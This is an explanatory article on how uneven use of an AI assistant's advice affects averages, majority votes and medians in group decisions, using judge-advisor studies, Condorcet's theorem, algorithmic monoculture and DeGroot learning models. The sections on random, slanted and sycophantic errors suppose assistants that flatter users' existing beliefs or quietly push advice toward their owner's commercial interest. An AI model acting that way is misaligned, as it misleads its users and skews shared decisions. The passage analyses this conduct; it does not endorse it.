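# Uneven human uptake of AI advice and its effect on collective decision quality

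## AI advice, uneven uptake and collective decisions: the basic ideas

Juries, committees, electorates and panels of forecasters combine many people's judgments into one decision. More and more people consult an AI assistant before making these judgments, and many consult the same one because only a few are widely used. People differ considerably in how they use the assistant's advice, and this unevenness could spread its mistakes through the group or contain them.

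Suppose a housing cooperative with a thousand members needs a new roof. Each member writes down an estimate of the cost, and the cooperative budgets for the average. All of them can ask the same AI assistant for an estimate. Three hundred copy its figure, another three hundred settle halfway between its figure and their own, and the other four hundred never ask. If the assistant is badly wrong, the guesses of those four hundred limit the effect of its error on the average. If it is right and the members' own guesses are poor, the same four hundred make the average less accurate.

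### Access, asking and weight

Uptake means how much a person uses AI advice. It depends on whether she has access to an assistant, whether she asks it, and how much the answer changes her decision. People with equal access can still use the advice very differently. One group member may consult the assistant on every question and move a tenth of the way towards each answer, while another consults it on one question in ten and copies the answer. Averaged over all their questions, both give the assistant the same weight, but the second member takes on its full error whenever she consults it.

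Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, likewise treat seeking advice and using it as separate stages. They also note that participants in most laboratory studies cannot choose whether they receive advice. Such studies therefore measure how much weight people give to advice they are given, but do not show who would have asked for it.

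In the standard laboratory procedure, the judge-advisor experiment, a participant (the judge) answers a question, sees someone else's answer (the advice), and then answers again. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), participants estimated the years of historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. In a second round, they saw each question again with their first estimate and an advisor's, then gave a final estimate. They did not learn the correct answers during the experiment, and they earned a bonus for accurate final estimates. The procedure is the same when the advisor is a machine.

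The usual measure is the weight on advice, the share of the distance from first answer to advice that the judge moves:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A member of the cooperative first guesses $100,000, sees the assistant's estimate of $140,000, and gives a final estimate of $120,000. Her weight on advice is (120 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 20/40 = 0.5, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means copying it.

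The measure is undefined when the advice equals the judge's first answer, because the formula then divides by zero. If the judge overshoots the advice or moves away from it, the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, and researchers have to decide what to do with it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reset such values to the nearer endpoint. The measure also needs numerical answers (*Advice taking when the stakes are high*, 2025). For yes-or-no questions, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, instead count how often people switch from their first answer to the AI's.

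The average weight a group gives to advice can also hide very different behaviour. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice-taking as a choice between ignoring the advice, copying it and settling somewhere in between. If the average weight is 0.5, everyone may have gone halfway, or half may have copied the advice and half ignored it. The answers are spread differently in these two cases, which matters for the quality of the group's decision.

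### Aversion, appreciation and reliance

Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine, when a human's equally good advice would get more. A weight of 0.2 on an assistant's advice does not by itself show distrust of machines, since people may give anyone's advice a low weight. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, used the term somewhat more narrowly, for choosing a human forecaster over a statistical formula that forecasts better. They give the example of a driver who excuses her own bad choice of route but loses confidence in her GPS when it makes the same mistake. Her reaction is aversion in the sense used here if she would still take equally good directions from a passenger.

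Algorithm appreciation, a term from Logg and colleagues, is the reverse tendency to give advice more weight because it comes from a machine. For example, a couple selling their flat might adjust their asking price more after getting a valuation from a website than after hearing the same valuation from a well-informed neighbour.

Both terms require a comparison with human advice of the same quality, which many loose claims about people "distrusting AI" lack. In the pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), every participant received AI advice and none received human advice, so the paper states that the design does not directly test aversion.

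Over-reliance and under-reliance, by contrast, describe whether a person was mistaken to follow or reject the advice. Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong and one's own answer was, or would have been, better. A traveller over-relies if she correctly remembers that a museum closes on Mondays but goes on a Monday because of an AI assistant's answer that it is open. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice when it is right and one's own answer is wrong, as when a doctor in an example from *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) dismisses an accurate AI diagnosis. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, distinct from the attitude of trust. For example, a hurried person may copy an answer she does not much trust.

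When the first answer and the advice conflict and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out for classification tasks:

| First answer | AI advice | Person keeps first answer | Person switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

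How often someone agrees with the assistant is a poor guide to where she stands in this table. A person who always switches to the assistant's answer never under-relies, but she over-relies whenever she was right and the assistant was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

The table also applies only when people form an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Outside the laboratory, people often ask the AI before they have formed any view. Whether they over-rely on it then depends on what they would have concluded alone, which nobody observes, so over-reliance is much harder to measure in records of real use than in an experiment.

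A person can be averse to algorithms and over-rely on one at the same time. For example, someone who moves 40% of the way towards a machine's wrong answer, but would have moved 70% of the way towards a human's equally wrong answer, shows both. Aversion only partly protects people from bad advice, and it makes them benefit less from good advice.

### Why crowds can beat their members

Suppose three people vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven people it is right about 92% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century. According to Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the theorem holds only if individuals do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated.

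If all eleven voters copy an assistant that is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time, and eleven thousand voters copying it would do no better. Copying also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence that the answer is right. A unanimous vote among five independent people who are each right 70% of the time is correct almost 99% of the time, but if all five copy the assistant, every vote is unanimous and 30% are wrong. Similarly, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a user cannot tell a unanimously wrong panel of AI systems from a unanimously right one by the verdicts alone.

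Numerical estimates behave in a similar way. Yaniv describes an estimate as the sum of the truth, a constant bias and a random error. Averaging shrinks the random part and leaves a bias that everyone shares untouched. Scott Page of the University of Michigan writes the expected squared error of an average of n people as

B² + Var/n + ((n − 1)/n) × Cov

where B is the average bias, Var the average variance of individual errors, and Cov the average covariance between two people's errors (how far they tend to miss in the same direction together). Let a thousand members have no bias, independent errors and a variance of 400, so that each is typically off by 20. The expected squared error of their average is then 0.4, a typical miss of about 0.6. Raise the covariance to 100 and it becomes 100.3, a typical miss of 10. Only the middle term falls steadily towards zero as people join, so recruiting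 another thousand members would barely help.

A second formula needs no assumptions about probability at all. For any set of numerical answers averaged into a crowd estimate:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

Diversity here is the average squared distance of the individual answers from the crowd estimate. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) credits the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994 in work on combining predictions. Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem.

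Say the roof ends up costing 100 and three members guessed 90, 105 and 120. Their average is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175. The squared distances from 105 are 225, 0 and 225, which average 150. Subtracting 150 from 175 gives the crowd's squared error of 25.

The identity holds because each person's error is the difference between her estimate and the crowd's, plus the crowd's error. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because differences from a mean add up to zero. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the proof line by line for a weighted average, in which some people's estimates count more than others'. In this form, the identity applies to averages and squared errors, and does not carry over directly to medians or majority votes.

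Suppose the same three members consult an assistant that estimates 110, only 10 too high, and each moves halfway toward that figure. Their estimates are now 100, 107.5 and 115. Their average individual squared error falls from 175 to 93.75, but diversity falls by more, from 150 to 37.5, so the crowd's squared error on the budget rises from 25 to 56.25.

The identity does not imply that more diversity makes a crowd more accurate. If the three guesses spread out to 60, 105 and 150, diversity rises ninefold, but the average individual squared error rises by the same amount and the crowd estimate stays at 105. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the theorem guarantees only that the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average individual squared error. Most members may still be more accurate than the crowd. If the true value is 100 and the guesses are 100, 100 and 130, the crowd estimate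 is 110, although two of the three members are exactly right.

### Random, slanted and sycophantic errors

An AI assistant's errors can look alike to a single user but have quite different effects on a group. The assistant may make random mistakes, with no consistent direction. It may be slanted, meaning it pushes all its users the same way for reasons other than truth or their interests. An assistant that quietly favours expensive materials because its owner sells them would be slanted. Slant of this kind is one form of misalignment, the general term for AI systems pursuing something other than what they should. Or the assistant may be sycophantic, tending to favour what the user already believes or wants, so the direction of its errors depends on the user. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such agreement reinforces existing beliefs and discourages people from checking them.

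A member who reads that the roof will cost 120 cannot tell whether a random mistake or a slant produced the figure. The difference hardly matters for her own decision, since she is 20 too high either way, but it matters when the cooperative averages its members' estimates. If the assistant makes random mistakes separately for each user, some estimates are too high, others are too low, and the errors cancel. If it gives everyone much the same answer to the same question, even a random mistake becomes a shared error in the cooperative's budget. Random mistakes would still cancel over many roofs, while a slant would not, but the cooperative is buying only one roof.

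Sycophancy is unusual because its effect on the average depends on how members already lean. Suppose all 1,000 members of a group consult an assistant that moves each member's estimate 10 further in the direction they already lean. If 500 lean high and 500 lean low, the average does not change, although most members may now be further from the truth and surer of themselves. If 700 lean high and 300 lean low, the average rises by 7 − 3 = 4, and the assistant in effect takes on the slant of the majority of its users. In a yes-or-no vote, an assistant that simply agrees with everyone changes no votes, so the harm is that a mistaken majority goes uncorrected.

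Uneven uptake also changes the effects of these faults in different ways. Suppose the three hundred members who lean low stop asking the assistant. If the assistant is slanted and adds 10 to the figure of everyone who asks, their abstention helps, because the push on the average falls from 10 to 7. If the assistant is sycophantic, their abstention does harm, because their downward pushes had been offsetting part of the majority's upward ones. Without them, the push on the average grows from 4 to 7, even though fewer people are listening to the assistant.

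## How one assistant's error spreads through a crowd that follows it unevenly

How much an assistant's error harms a group's decision depends partly on how the group combines its members' answers. An average, a majority vote and a median can respond quite differently to the same uneven uptake. The simplest illustration is a model in which everyone answers one question once, without discussion. The model and its figures are illustrations, not published results, and this section cites research where it addresses the same points.

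### Averages

Let u_i be the error in member i's own first answer (the answer minus the truth), w_i the weight she gives the advice, and b the error in the advice, which is the same for everyone. She moves a share w_i of the way from her answer to the advice, so her final error is

(1 − w_i)u_i + w_i·b

Averaging this over the group involves the average of the products w_i·u_i. That average equals w̄ū + Cov(w,u), where bars mark averages and Cov(w,u) is the covariance between members' weights and their errors. The crowd estimate is therefore off by

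(1 − w̄)ū + w̄b − Cov(w,u)

This formula includes the average weight but not the spread of the weights. Suppose the assistant's figure for the housing cooperative's roof is 10 too high. Members' own errors average 0 with a standard deviation of 20, the average weight is 0.4, and weights are unrelated to errors. The budget is then 4 too high whether everyone moves 40% of the way to the assistant's figure or half the members move 80% and the rest ignore it.

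| | Everyone at 0.4 | Half at 0.8, half at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd's error | 4 | 4 |
| Average individual squared error | 160 | 240 |
| Diversity | 144 | 224 |

Members are less accurate on average when uptake is uneven. If everyone gives the advice a weight of 0.4, each member's expected squared error is 0.6² × 400 + 4² = 160. If half give it a weight of 0.8 and half ignore it, the expected squared errors are 0.2² × 400 + 8² = 80 and 400, which average 240. In general, uneven weights add Var(w) × (σ² + b²) to the average individual squared error, where σ is the standard deviation of members' own errors. Here that is 0.16 × 500 = 80. Uneven weights add the same amount to diversity, so the crowd's squared error stays at 16.

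This cancellation is only approximate in small groups, where members' own errors rarely average to exactly zero. For a committee of ten, the expected squared error of the average is 30.4 with even weights and 36.8 with uneven ones. With a thousand members, the difference is below 0.1.

Average uptake matters much more. Each extra 0.1 of average weight moves the cooperative's budget by 1 towards the assistant's error. Whether that is harmful depends on ū, the error the crowd would have made alone. If members would have guessed 10 too low on average, an assistant that is 10 too high cancels their error at an average weight of 0.5, and further uptake makes the budget worse only beyond that point.

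The covariance term depends on who relies on the assistant. Suppose half the members are builders who know the right price, and half are novices who all guess 30 too high. Without an assistant, the budget is 15 too high. They then consult the assistant whose estimate is 10 too high, again with an average weight of 0.4. If everyone gives it the same weight, the budget is 13 too high. If only the novices use it, each at 0.8, the budget is 7 too high. If only the builders use it, each at 0.8, the budget is 19 too high, which is worse than having no assistant.

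The direction of people's errors matters here as well as their size. If the novices' guesses were far off but too low as often as too high, relying more heavily on the advice would make each novice more accurate without moving a large group's average. *Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy* gives some reason to expect the favourable pattern. In its model, better-informed people give advice less weight because they expect less correction from it, and a controlled experiment confirmed this. How closely reliance on AI in particular tracks skill has to be determined by experiment.

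### Advice that echoes the user

A sycophantic assistant hands part of the user's own error back to her. Let the error in its advice be b + s·u_i, where s measures the sycophancy. At s = 0 the advice does not depend on what she believes. At s = 1 it is simply her own answer plus any slant b. Her final error is then

[1 − w_i(1 − s)]u_i + w_i·b

and the crowd's error is

[1 − w̄(1 − s)]ū + w̄b − (1 − s)Cov(w,u)

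Suppose an assistant has no slant, a crowd's own guesses average 15 too high, and every user gives the assistant's advice a weight of 0.4. The crowd's average error then falls to 9 at s = 0 and to 12 at s = 0.5. At s = 1 it stays at 15, however many people ask. When s exceeds 1, the assistant exaggerates what users already believe, and at s = 1.5 the error grows to 18.

Sycophancy also removes the benefit of having the novices do the consulting. With an honest assistant that makes no error, the cooperative's budget is 9 too high if builders and novices give it equal weight, but only 3 too high if the novices do all the consulting. At s = 1 it makes no difference who consults. At s = 1.5 the novices' heavier use makes the budget 21 too high instead of 18.

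At s = 1, the crowd's error is ū + w̄b, so an assistant that agrees with each user and then slants its advice a little in its owner's favour leaves the crowd's original error in place and adds a new one. If everyone gives the advice the same weight, the answers also stay as varied as before, so checking that the crowd's opinions are still diverse would not reveal the slant.

### Majority votes

An assistant's error shifts a crowd's average estimate in proportion to uptake, but it changes the result of a majority vote only when uptake passes a threshold. Suppose a share q of a large electorate copies an assistant that is wrong on a yes-or-no question, while everyone else votes independently and is right with probability 0.7. The expected share of correct votes is (1 − q) × 0.7, which falls below one half once q passes 28.6%. As q crosses that point, the majority goes from almost certainly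 right to almost certainly wrong.

If independent voters are each right with probability p, the majority in a large group is likely to be wrong once the share of voters copying a wrong answer exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). This threshold is 44% when independent voters are right 90% of the time, but only 17% at 60% and 9% at 55%, so a small share of copiers can make the majority wrong on hard questions. In smaller groups, the majority's accuracy falls more gradually as the share of copiers grows. In a committee of 101 where 20 members copy the wrong answer, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

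Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of questions, far more often than any voter. If fewer than 28.6% of voters copy it, a large electorate is right nearly every time. If more than that copy it, the electorate is right only when the assistant is, so the electorate's accuracy falls to 95%. *Are good leaders truly good* finds a similar paradox with opinion leaders, the political figures or commentators whose views voters adopt, in that Condorcet's theorem can fail because the leader is reliable.

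The same mechanism can help when people do badly on their own. If independent voters are right only 40% of the time, the majority vote of a large group is almost certainly wrong. If the assistant is correct, the majority is likely to be right once more than a sixth of the voters copy its answer.

In a small jury, a juror who copies a more accurate one can become more accurate while making the jury less accurate. Futility Closet's *jury duty* (2013) retells an example from the mathematician Gábor Székely. Juror A is wrong 5% of the time, B, C and D 10% and E 20%. Voting independently, the five reach a wrong verdict about 1% of the time. If E copies A, E's error rate drops from 20% to 5%, but the jury's rises to 1.5%, because whenever A is wrong, E is too, and one more mistake makes a wrong majority. If all four copy A, the jury is wrong 5% of the time.

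The effect of a wrong answer also depends on which voters copy the assistant. Suppose half the electorate is right 85% of the time and the other half 55%, so the average is still 70%. The wrong answer wins the vote once 36.4% of the whole electorate copies it if all the copiers come from the weaker half, but 23.5% is enough if they all come from the stronger half.

### Clusters of heavy users

Because of the threshold, variation in uptake across groups can matter as much as average uptake. Suppose many large committees each decide by majority vote on a question the assistant gets wrong, and members who judge independently are right 70% of the time.

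| Average uptake | How committees share it | Committees that go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% in every committee | None |
| 25% | 50% in half, none in the rest | Half |
| 25% | 30% in five-sixths, none in the rest | Five-sixths |
| 25% | 100% in a quarter, none in the rest | A quarter |
| 35% | 35% in every committee | All |
| 35% | 70% in half, none in the rest | Half |

At 25% average uptake, the assistant's error changes committee decisions if its users are clustered, but not if they are spread evenly. At 35%, an even spread lets the error through, while clustering limits it by leaving some committees free of the assistant's influence. The most harmful pattern at 25% puts as many committees as possible just over the threshold, which could make up to seven-eighths of them wrong. Packing all the users into a quarter of the committees does less harm, because most of their votes are wasted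 on decisions that the assistant already controls.

Groups that average numerical estimates have no such threshold. If several large cooperatives consult the assistant that is 10 too high, and their members' own errors average zero, then each budget is 4 too high when every cooperative gives the advice a weight of 0.4. If half the cooperatives give it a weight of 0.8 and the rest ignore it, half the budgets are 8 too high and the others are correct. The average error is the same, but the average squared error doubles from 16 to 32. Concentrating uptake in some cooperatives therefore does more harm if one large error is worse than two small ones, though it also leaves some accurate budgets for comparison.

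### Medians

Groups often take the median, the middle answer, to protect themselves from extreme values. The median protects them less well when many people give the same wrong answer. Suppose 30% of a large crowd copy an answer that is 10 too high, and the other answers form a bell curve around the truth with a standard deviation of 20. The mean rises by 3, but the median rises by 10. Only 48% of the answers are less than 10 too high, and the next 30% are exactly 10 too high, so the middle answer is one of the copies.

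If the copied answer is 100 too high, the mean rises to 30 but the median only to about 11, because the median depends on how many answers lie above it, not on how far above they lie. With these numbers, the median is less accurate than the mean until the copied error reaches about 38, and more accurate after that. If more than half the crowd copies, the median is the copied answer, however wrong it is.

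Unlike the mean, the median depends on how unevenly people follow the advice. Uneven uptake makes the median's error larger when the advice is wrong by a modest, believable amount, and smaller when it is grossly wrong. If everyone moved 30% of the way towards the advice, the mean and median would both be off by 3 for the small error and by 30 for the large one. If 30% of people copy the advice fully and 70% ignore it, the average weight is the same, but the median is off by 10 for the small error and by about 11 for the large one.

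### Condorcet's theorem with correlated votes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that people vote independently just because they do not influence one another. A secret ballot stops votes from affecting each other, but voters may still have heard the same misleading witness or read the same report. Such common causes usually make their errors correlated.

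The classic model is due to Boland, Proschan and Tong, who in 1989 added an opinion leader whom each voter copies with some probability π. An assistant that gives everyone the same answer plays the same role. Karge (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, extends this to votes with any number of options and voters of unequal skill. Let Δp be the margin by which voters, judging alone, favour the right option over any rival on average. A large electorate still finds the right option, even under a leader who is wrong, provided that

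π < Δp / (Δp + 1)

With two options and voters who are right 70% of the time, Δp is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The limit is then 0.4/1.4, the same 28.6% as above.

The result comes with a guarantee for finite groups, but it can be weak. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives an example with 100 voters, five options and Δp = 0.3, where each voter has a 10% chance of copying the leader and the leader is right half the time. Copying is well below the limit of 23%, yet the formula guarantees only a 0.48 probability of a correct result. This is a worst-case bound and the true probability may be much higher, but it shows that a rate of copying that is safe in a very large electorate is not automatically safe in a group of 100.

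Ladha (1991), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, let voters' choices be correlated in pairs and limited the average correlation, rather than modelling a leader. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) summarises this line of work as showing that majorities still outperform individuals if positive correlation stays below certain bounds. Stronger correlation can erode or reverse the benefit of numbers, while some forms of negative correlation, where one person tends to be right when another is wrong, can increase it.

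Karge connects the two approaches by showing that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². Copying at the 28.6% threshold therefore produces a correlation of only about 0.08, which might look harmless in voting data.

Low correlation can be even more misleading when the assistant is good. Suppose 40% of voters copy an assistant that is right 95% of the time, while the others are right 70% of the time. Karge's formula then gives a correlation of just under 0.05 between two votes. The correlation is low because the assistant rarely errs, but whenever it does, only 42% of the votes are correct and the majority is wrong.

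*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states the general condition. Let S be everything the voters have in common on a question, and p(S) each voter's accuracy given S. As the group grows, leaving aside exact ties, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. Shared causes therefore keep a large group's error rate above zero only if they sometimes make the typical voter less accurate than a coin toss. If 20% of voters copy the assistant, a wrong answer from it lowers average accuracy from 70% to 56%, so the majority's error rate still approaches zero. If 40% copy it, a wrong answer lowers average accuracy to 42%, and the majority's error rate approaches the assistant's.

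Aksu also gives an effective committee size, the number of independent voters whose vote share would fluctuate as much as the correlated group's. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members have an effective size of about ten. Using this measure to predict how often the majority is right can be misleading. Suppose the voters and the assistant are each right 70% of the time. If 20% of voters copy the assistant, the correlation is 0.04 and the effective size approaches 25 as the electorate grows. Twenty-five independent voters would be right about 98% of the time, but a very large electorate of this kind is almost always right. If 40% copy, the effective size is about six. Five or seven independent voters would be wrong 13% to 16% of the time, but the large electorate is wrong 30% of the time.

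Trying to restore Condorcet's optimism by treating the shared cause as known creates a dilemma. Once we fix the assistant's answer, the remaining differences between voters may well be independent. But doing so also singles out the questions on which the assistant misled people, and on those the voters may be worse than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the tension between independence and competence, and concludes that even an enormous group can be right only about as often as the shared facts support the right answer. Dietrich and List made a related point earlier, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, about juries whose members all depend on one body of evidence.

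A wide margin of victory doesn't mean the majority is right. *Courts of Many Minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2011) compares a large electorate of independent voters, each right 51% of the time, with one that follows a mistaken leader. The independent voters usually reach the right answer by a narrow margin, while the followers reach the wrong one by a landslide. If 60% of voters copy a wrong assistant and the rest are right 70% of the time, the wrong side wins by 72 to 28.

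### Several assistants

A natural remedy is for people to use different assistants. Suppose the averaging model has four assistants with equal numbers of users, an average weight of 0.4 each, and a typical error of 10 each. The typical error they add to the crowd estimate falls from 4 with one assistant to 2 if their errors are independent, but only to about 3.3 if their errors are correlated at 0.6. The benefit therefore depends on how similar the errors of real AI models are, which researchers have measured.

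A majority vote can be wrong less often when voters copy different assistants. Suppose 40% of a large electorate copies an assistant, and the rest vote independently and are each right 70% of the time. If all the copiers use the same assistant and it is wrong on one question in ten, the majority is also wrong on one in ten. If they split equally between two assistants that each err that often, but independently, the majority is wrong only when both assistants are, on one question in a hundred. When only one assistant is wrong, the other's users (20% of the electorate) and the independent voters who are right (42%) form a 62% majority.

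A single user can also consult several assistants. Sasahara and colleagues extend Condorcet's theorem to this case and calculate how often she would see a divided panel, meaning one with at least two advisers on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the panel is visibly divided in about 61% of cases. If the advisers are right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel is divided more often than its majority is right. At 70% accuracy, this happens with 14 or more advisers.

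Disagreement is often a side effect of consulting many independent advisers, but a user may take it as a reason to ignore them all. More caution is sometimes justified. In a panel of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

Tsuchiya and Baba found that people shown three AI predictions relied on them more when all three agreed. That is sensible only if the AIs' errors are largely independent. Consulting several similar assistants could therefore make people more likely to adopt the errors those assistants share.

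### Many decision-makers, one algorithm

Economists and computer scientists study a related problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Each firm or bank decides for itself and nobody adds up their answers, but their decisions still interact. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analyse two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a more accurate algorithmic ranking available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

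In an invented example of what can go wrong, a firm has three candidates, only one of whom is good. The firm's own ranking puts her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm's does 70% of the time. In either ranking, if she isn't first, she is equally likely to be second or third.

| Rankings the two firms use | Chance that one of them hires the good candidate |
|---|---|
| Both use their own | 88% |
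| One uses its own, the other the algorithm | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 85% |

When both firms use their own rankings, the first firm finds the candidate 60% of the time. If it misses her, the second firm, using its own ranking, finds her 70% of the time. When both use the algorithm and the first firm misses her, the second firm takes the next name on the same list, which is hers only half the time.

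Uneven uptake gives the best combined result in this example, but each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If the rival uses it, a firm hires the good candidate 42.5% of the time by using it too and 40.5% by relying on its own ranking. If the rival does not, the figures are 50.5% and 44%. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm, and their combined result is the worst in the table.

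Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that two competing firms would both rationally adopt, even though independent human judgment would have produced better hires overall. This can happen without any sudden failure of the algorithm. The first condition is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on the same list. The second is that the firm hiring second benefits if its rival chose with a less accurate ranking.

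Raghavan himself has since argued that the danger is smaller than critics suppose. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that human judges are not independent either. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent, so replacing them with one algorithm loses less diversity than it does in models that treat human judges as independent. They add that firms free to choose will look for independent information when it benefits them. They cite a result that the best possible total quality of hires is at most twice what such firms achieve, and usually much less than twice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

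Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm could combine the information in many. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, they compared firms with separate noisy estimates of each candidate, firms sharing one such estimate, and firms sharing the average of all the separate estimates. The shared average did best, the separate estimates came close behind, and the single shared estimate was further back. They concede that building a combined algorithm may be too expensive in practice, because someone still has to collect all the separate information.

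The argument from competition seems convincing for hiring but much less so for voting. A firm that finds good candidates the algorithm missed gets to employ them. A voter who spends an evening checking the assistant's answer does all the work herself, but everyone shares the benefit of a better decision, and her one vote will rarely change the result. The factor-of-two limit is also fairly loose, since on its own it would allow half of the achievable quality to be lost.

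### Assumptions that fail in practice

All these models simplify, and some of the simplifications affect the conclusions. In the illustrative model, people answer without talking to each other, whereas *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) treats a vote as the end point of communication between people who are also under outside influence. Studying influence that repeats over time requires separate models.

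The model also has everyone answer at once. Stickler, Ott and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions*, simulated ideal observers who gather evidence until they are sufficiently sure. Some of the evidence was common to all and the rest was private. The first to decide were less accurate than someone deciding alone, although they were just as confident. They had often decided early because the common evidence happened to be misleading, while private evidence against it still held others back. A majority vote among the early deciders helped only modestly. A group that acts on the first few replies may therefore be more exposed to a shared error than the one-shot model implies.

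People's errors are also sometimes correlated with the assistant's. The 28.6% threshold assumes that independent voters are still right 70% of the time on the questions the assistant gets wrong. If those questions tend to be hard for people too, and only 55% of independent voters get them right, the majority will be wrong once about 9% of the electorate copies the assistant.

The most important assumption is that people give good and bad advice the same weight. An error spreads only when people copy wrong answers, and they may do that much more or less often than they copy answers on average. Suppose two large towns vote on many questions with the help of an assistant that is right 90% of the time. In both, voters copy its answer 30% of the time on average, and when they don't copy, they are right 70% of the time. Voters in the first town are good at spotting mistakes, so they copy the assistant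 32% of the time when it is right and 12% when it is wrong. In the second town, voters find its mistakes persuasive and copy it 28% of the time when it is right and 48% when it is wrong. The majority in the first town almost always overrules the assistant's errors, while the majority in the second adopts nearly all of them and is wrong on about one question in ten.

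## Models of repeated influence: social networks, retraining and skill loss

People often consult an assistant many times and talk to each other in between. They also write things that its developers may later use as training data, and their skills can change as they rely on it. The one-shot model leaves this out. When influence repeats, the pattern of uptake affects whose views persist through the discussion and who can still judge without help.

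### Learning by repeated averaging

Most of this work builds on DeGroot learning, which Morris DeGroot described in 1974. Each person starts with an estimate. In every round, she replaces it with a weighted average of the current estimates of the people she listens to, usually including herself, and the weights never change.

Anna and Ben, two members of the housing cooperative, estimate the cost of the roof at $100,000 and $140,000. In each round, Anna gives her own view a weight of 0.9 and Ben's 0.1, while Ben gives his own view 0.7 and Anna's 0.3. Their estimates are $104,000 and $128,000 after one round, $106,400 and $120,800 after two, and eventually both settle on $110,000. This consensus gives Anna's first estimate a weight of 75% and Ben's 25%, because Ben gives her view three times the weight she gives his.

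Larger groups also reach a consensus if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, and opinions do not cycle. The consensus is again a weighted average of the first estimates, and a person's influence is her weight in that average. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, cite a 2010 result by Golub and Jackson that the consensus comes arbitrarily close to the truth as the network grows if each person's share of the influence shrinks toward zero.

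If first estimates have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the consensus is σ² times the sum of everyone's squared influence. If σ = 20 and one member keeps a tenth of the influence however many others join, the typical error never falls below 2, because a tenth of her error always remains.

### An assistant that learns from its users

Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI system to this network. It has no information of its own and no slant. It only averages what people currently believe and feeds the result back to them:

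a(t+1) = ρ·a(t) + (1 − ρ)·Σ α_j p_j(t)

p_i(t+1) = (1 − β_i)·Σ T_ij p_j(t) + β_i·a(t)

Here p_i(t) is person i's belief in round t, T_ij is the weight she gives person j, and a(t) is the assistant's output. The training weight α_j is person j's share of the training data, so the weights add up to 1, and someone who writes a lot online might have a large one. The reliance term β_i resembles the weight on advice, but it applies in every round and weighs the assistant's output relative to what she hears from other people. When the retraining term ρ is near 0, the assistant tracks current opinion closely, and when it is near 1, the assistant changes slowly. The learning gap is the distance between the final consensus and the plain average of everyone's first estimates, which is the best estimate possible from the group's information.

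The main results concern two groups of unequal size whose members listen mostly to their own group. Suppose two-thirds of the cooperative live in a large building and one-third in a small one, and members are five times as likely to be in touch with someone in their own building as with someone in the other. First estimates average $200,000 in the large building and $100,000 in the small one, so the benchmark is $166,700. Without an assistant, the cooperative settles on $175,900. The large building has two-thirds of the members but 76% of the influence, because its residents hear little from the small one.

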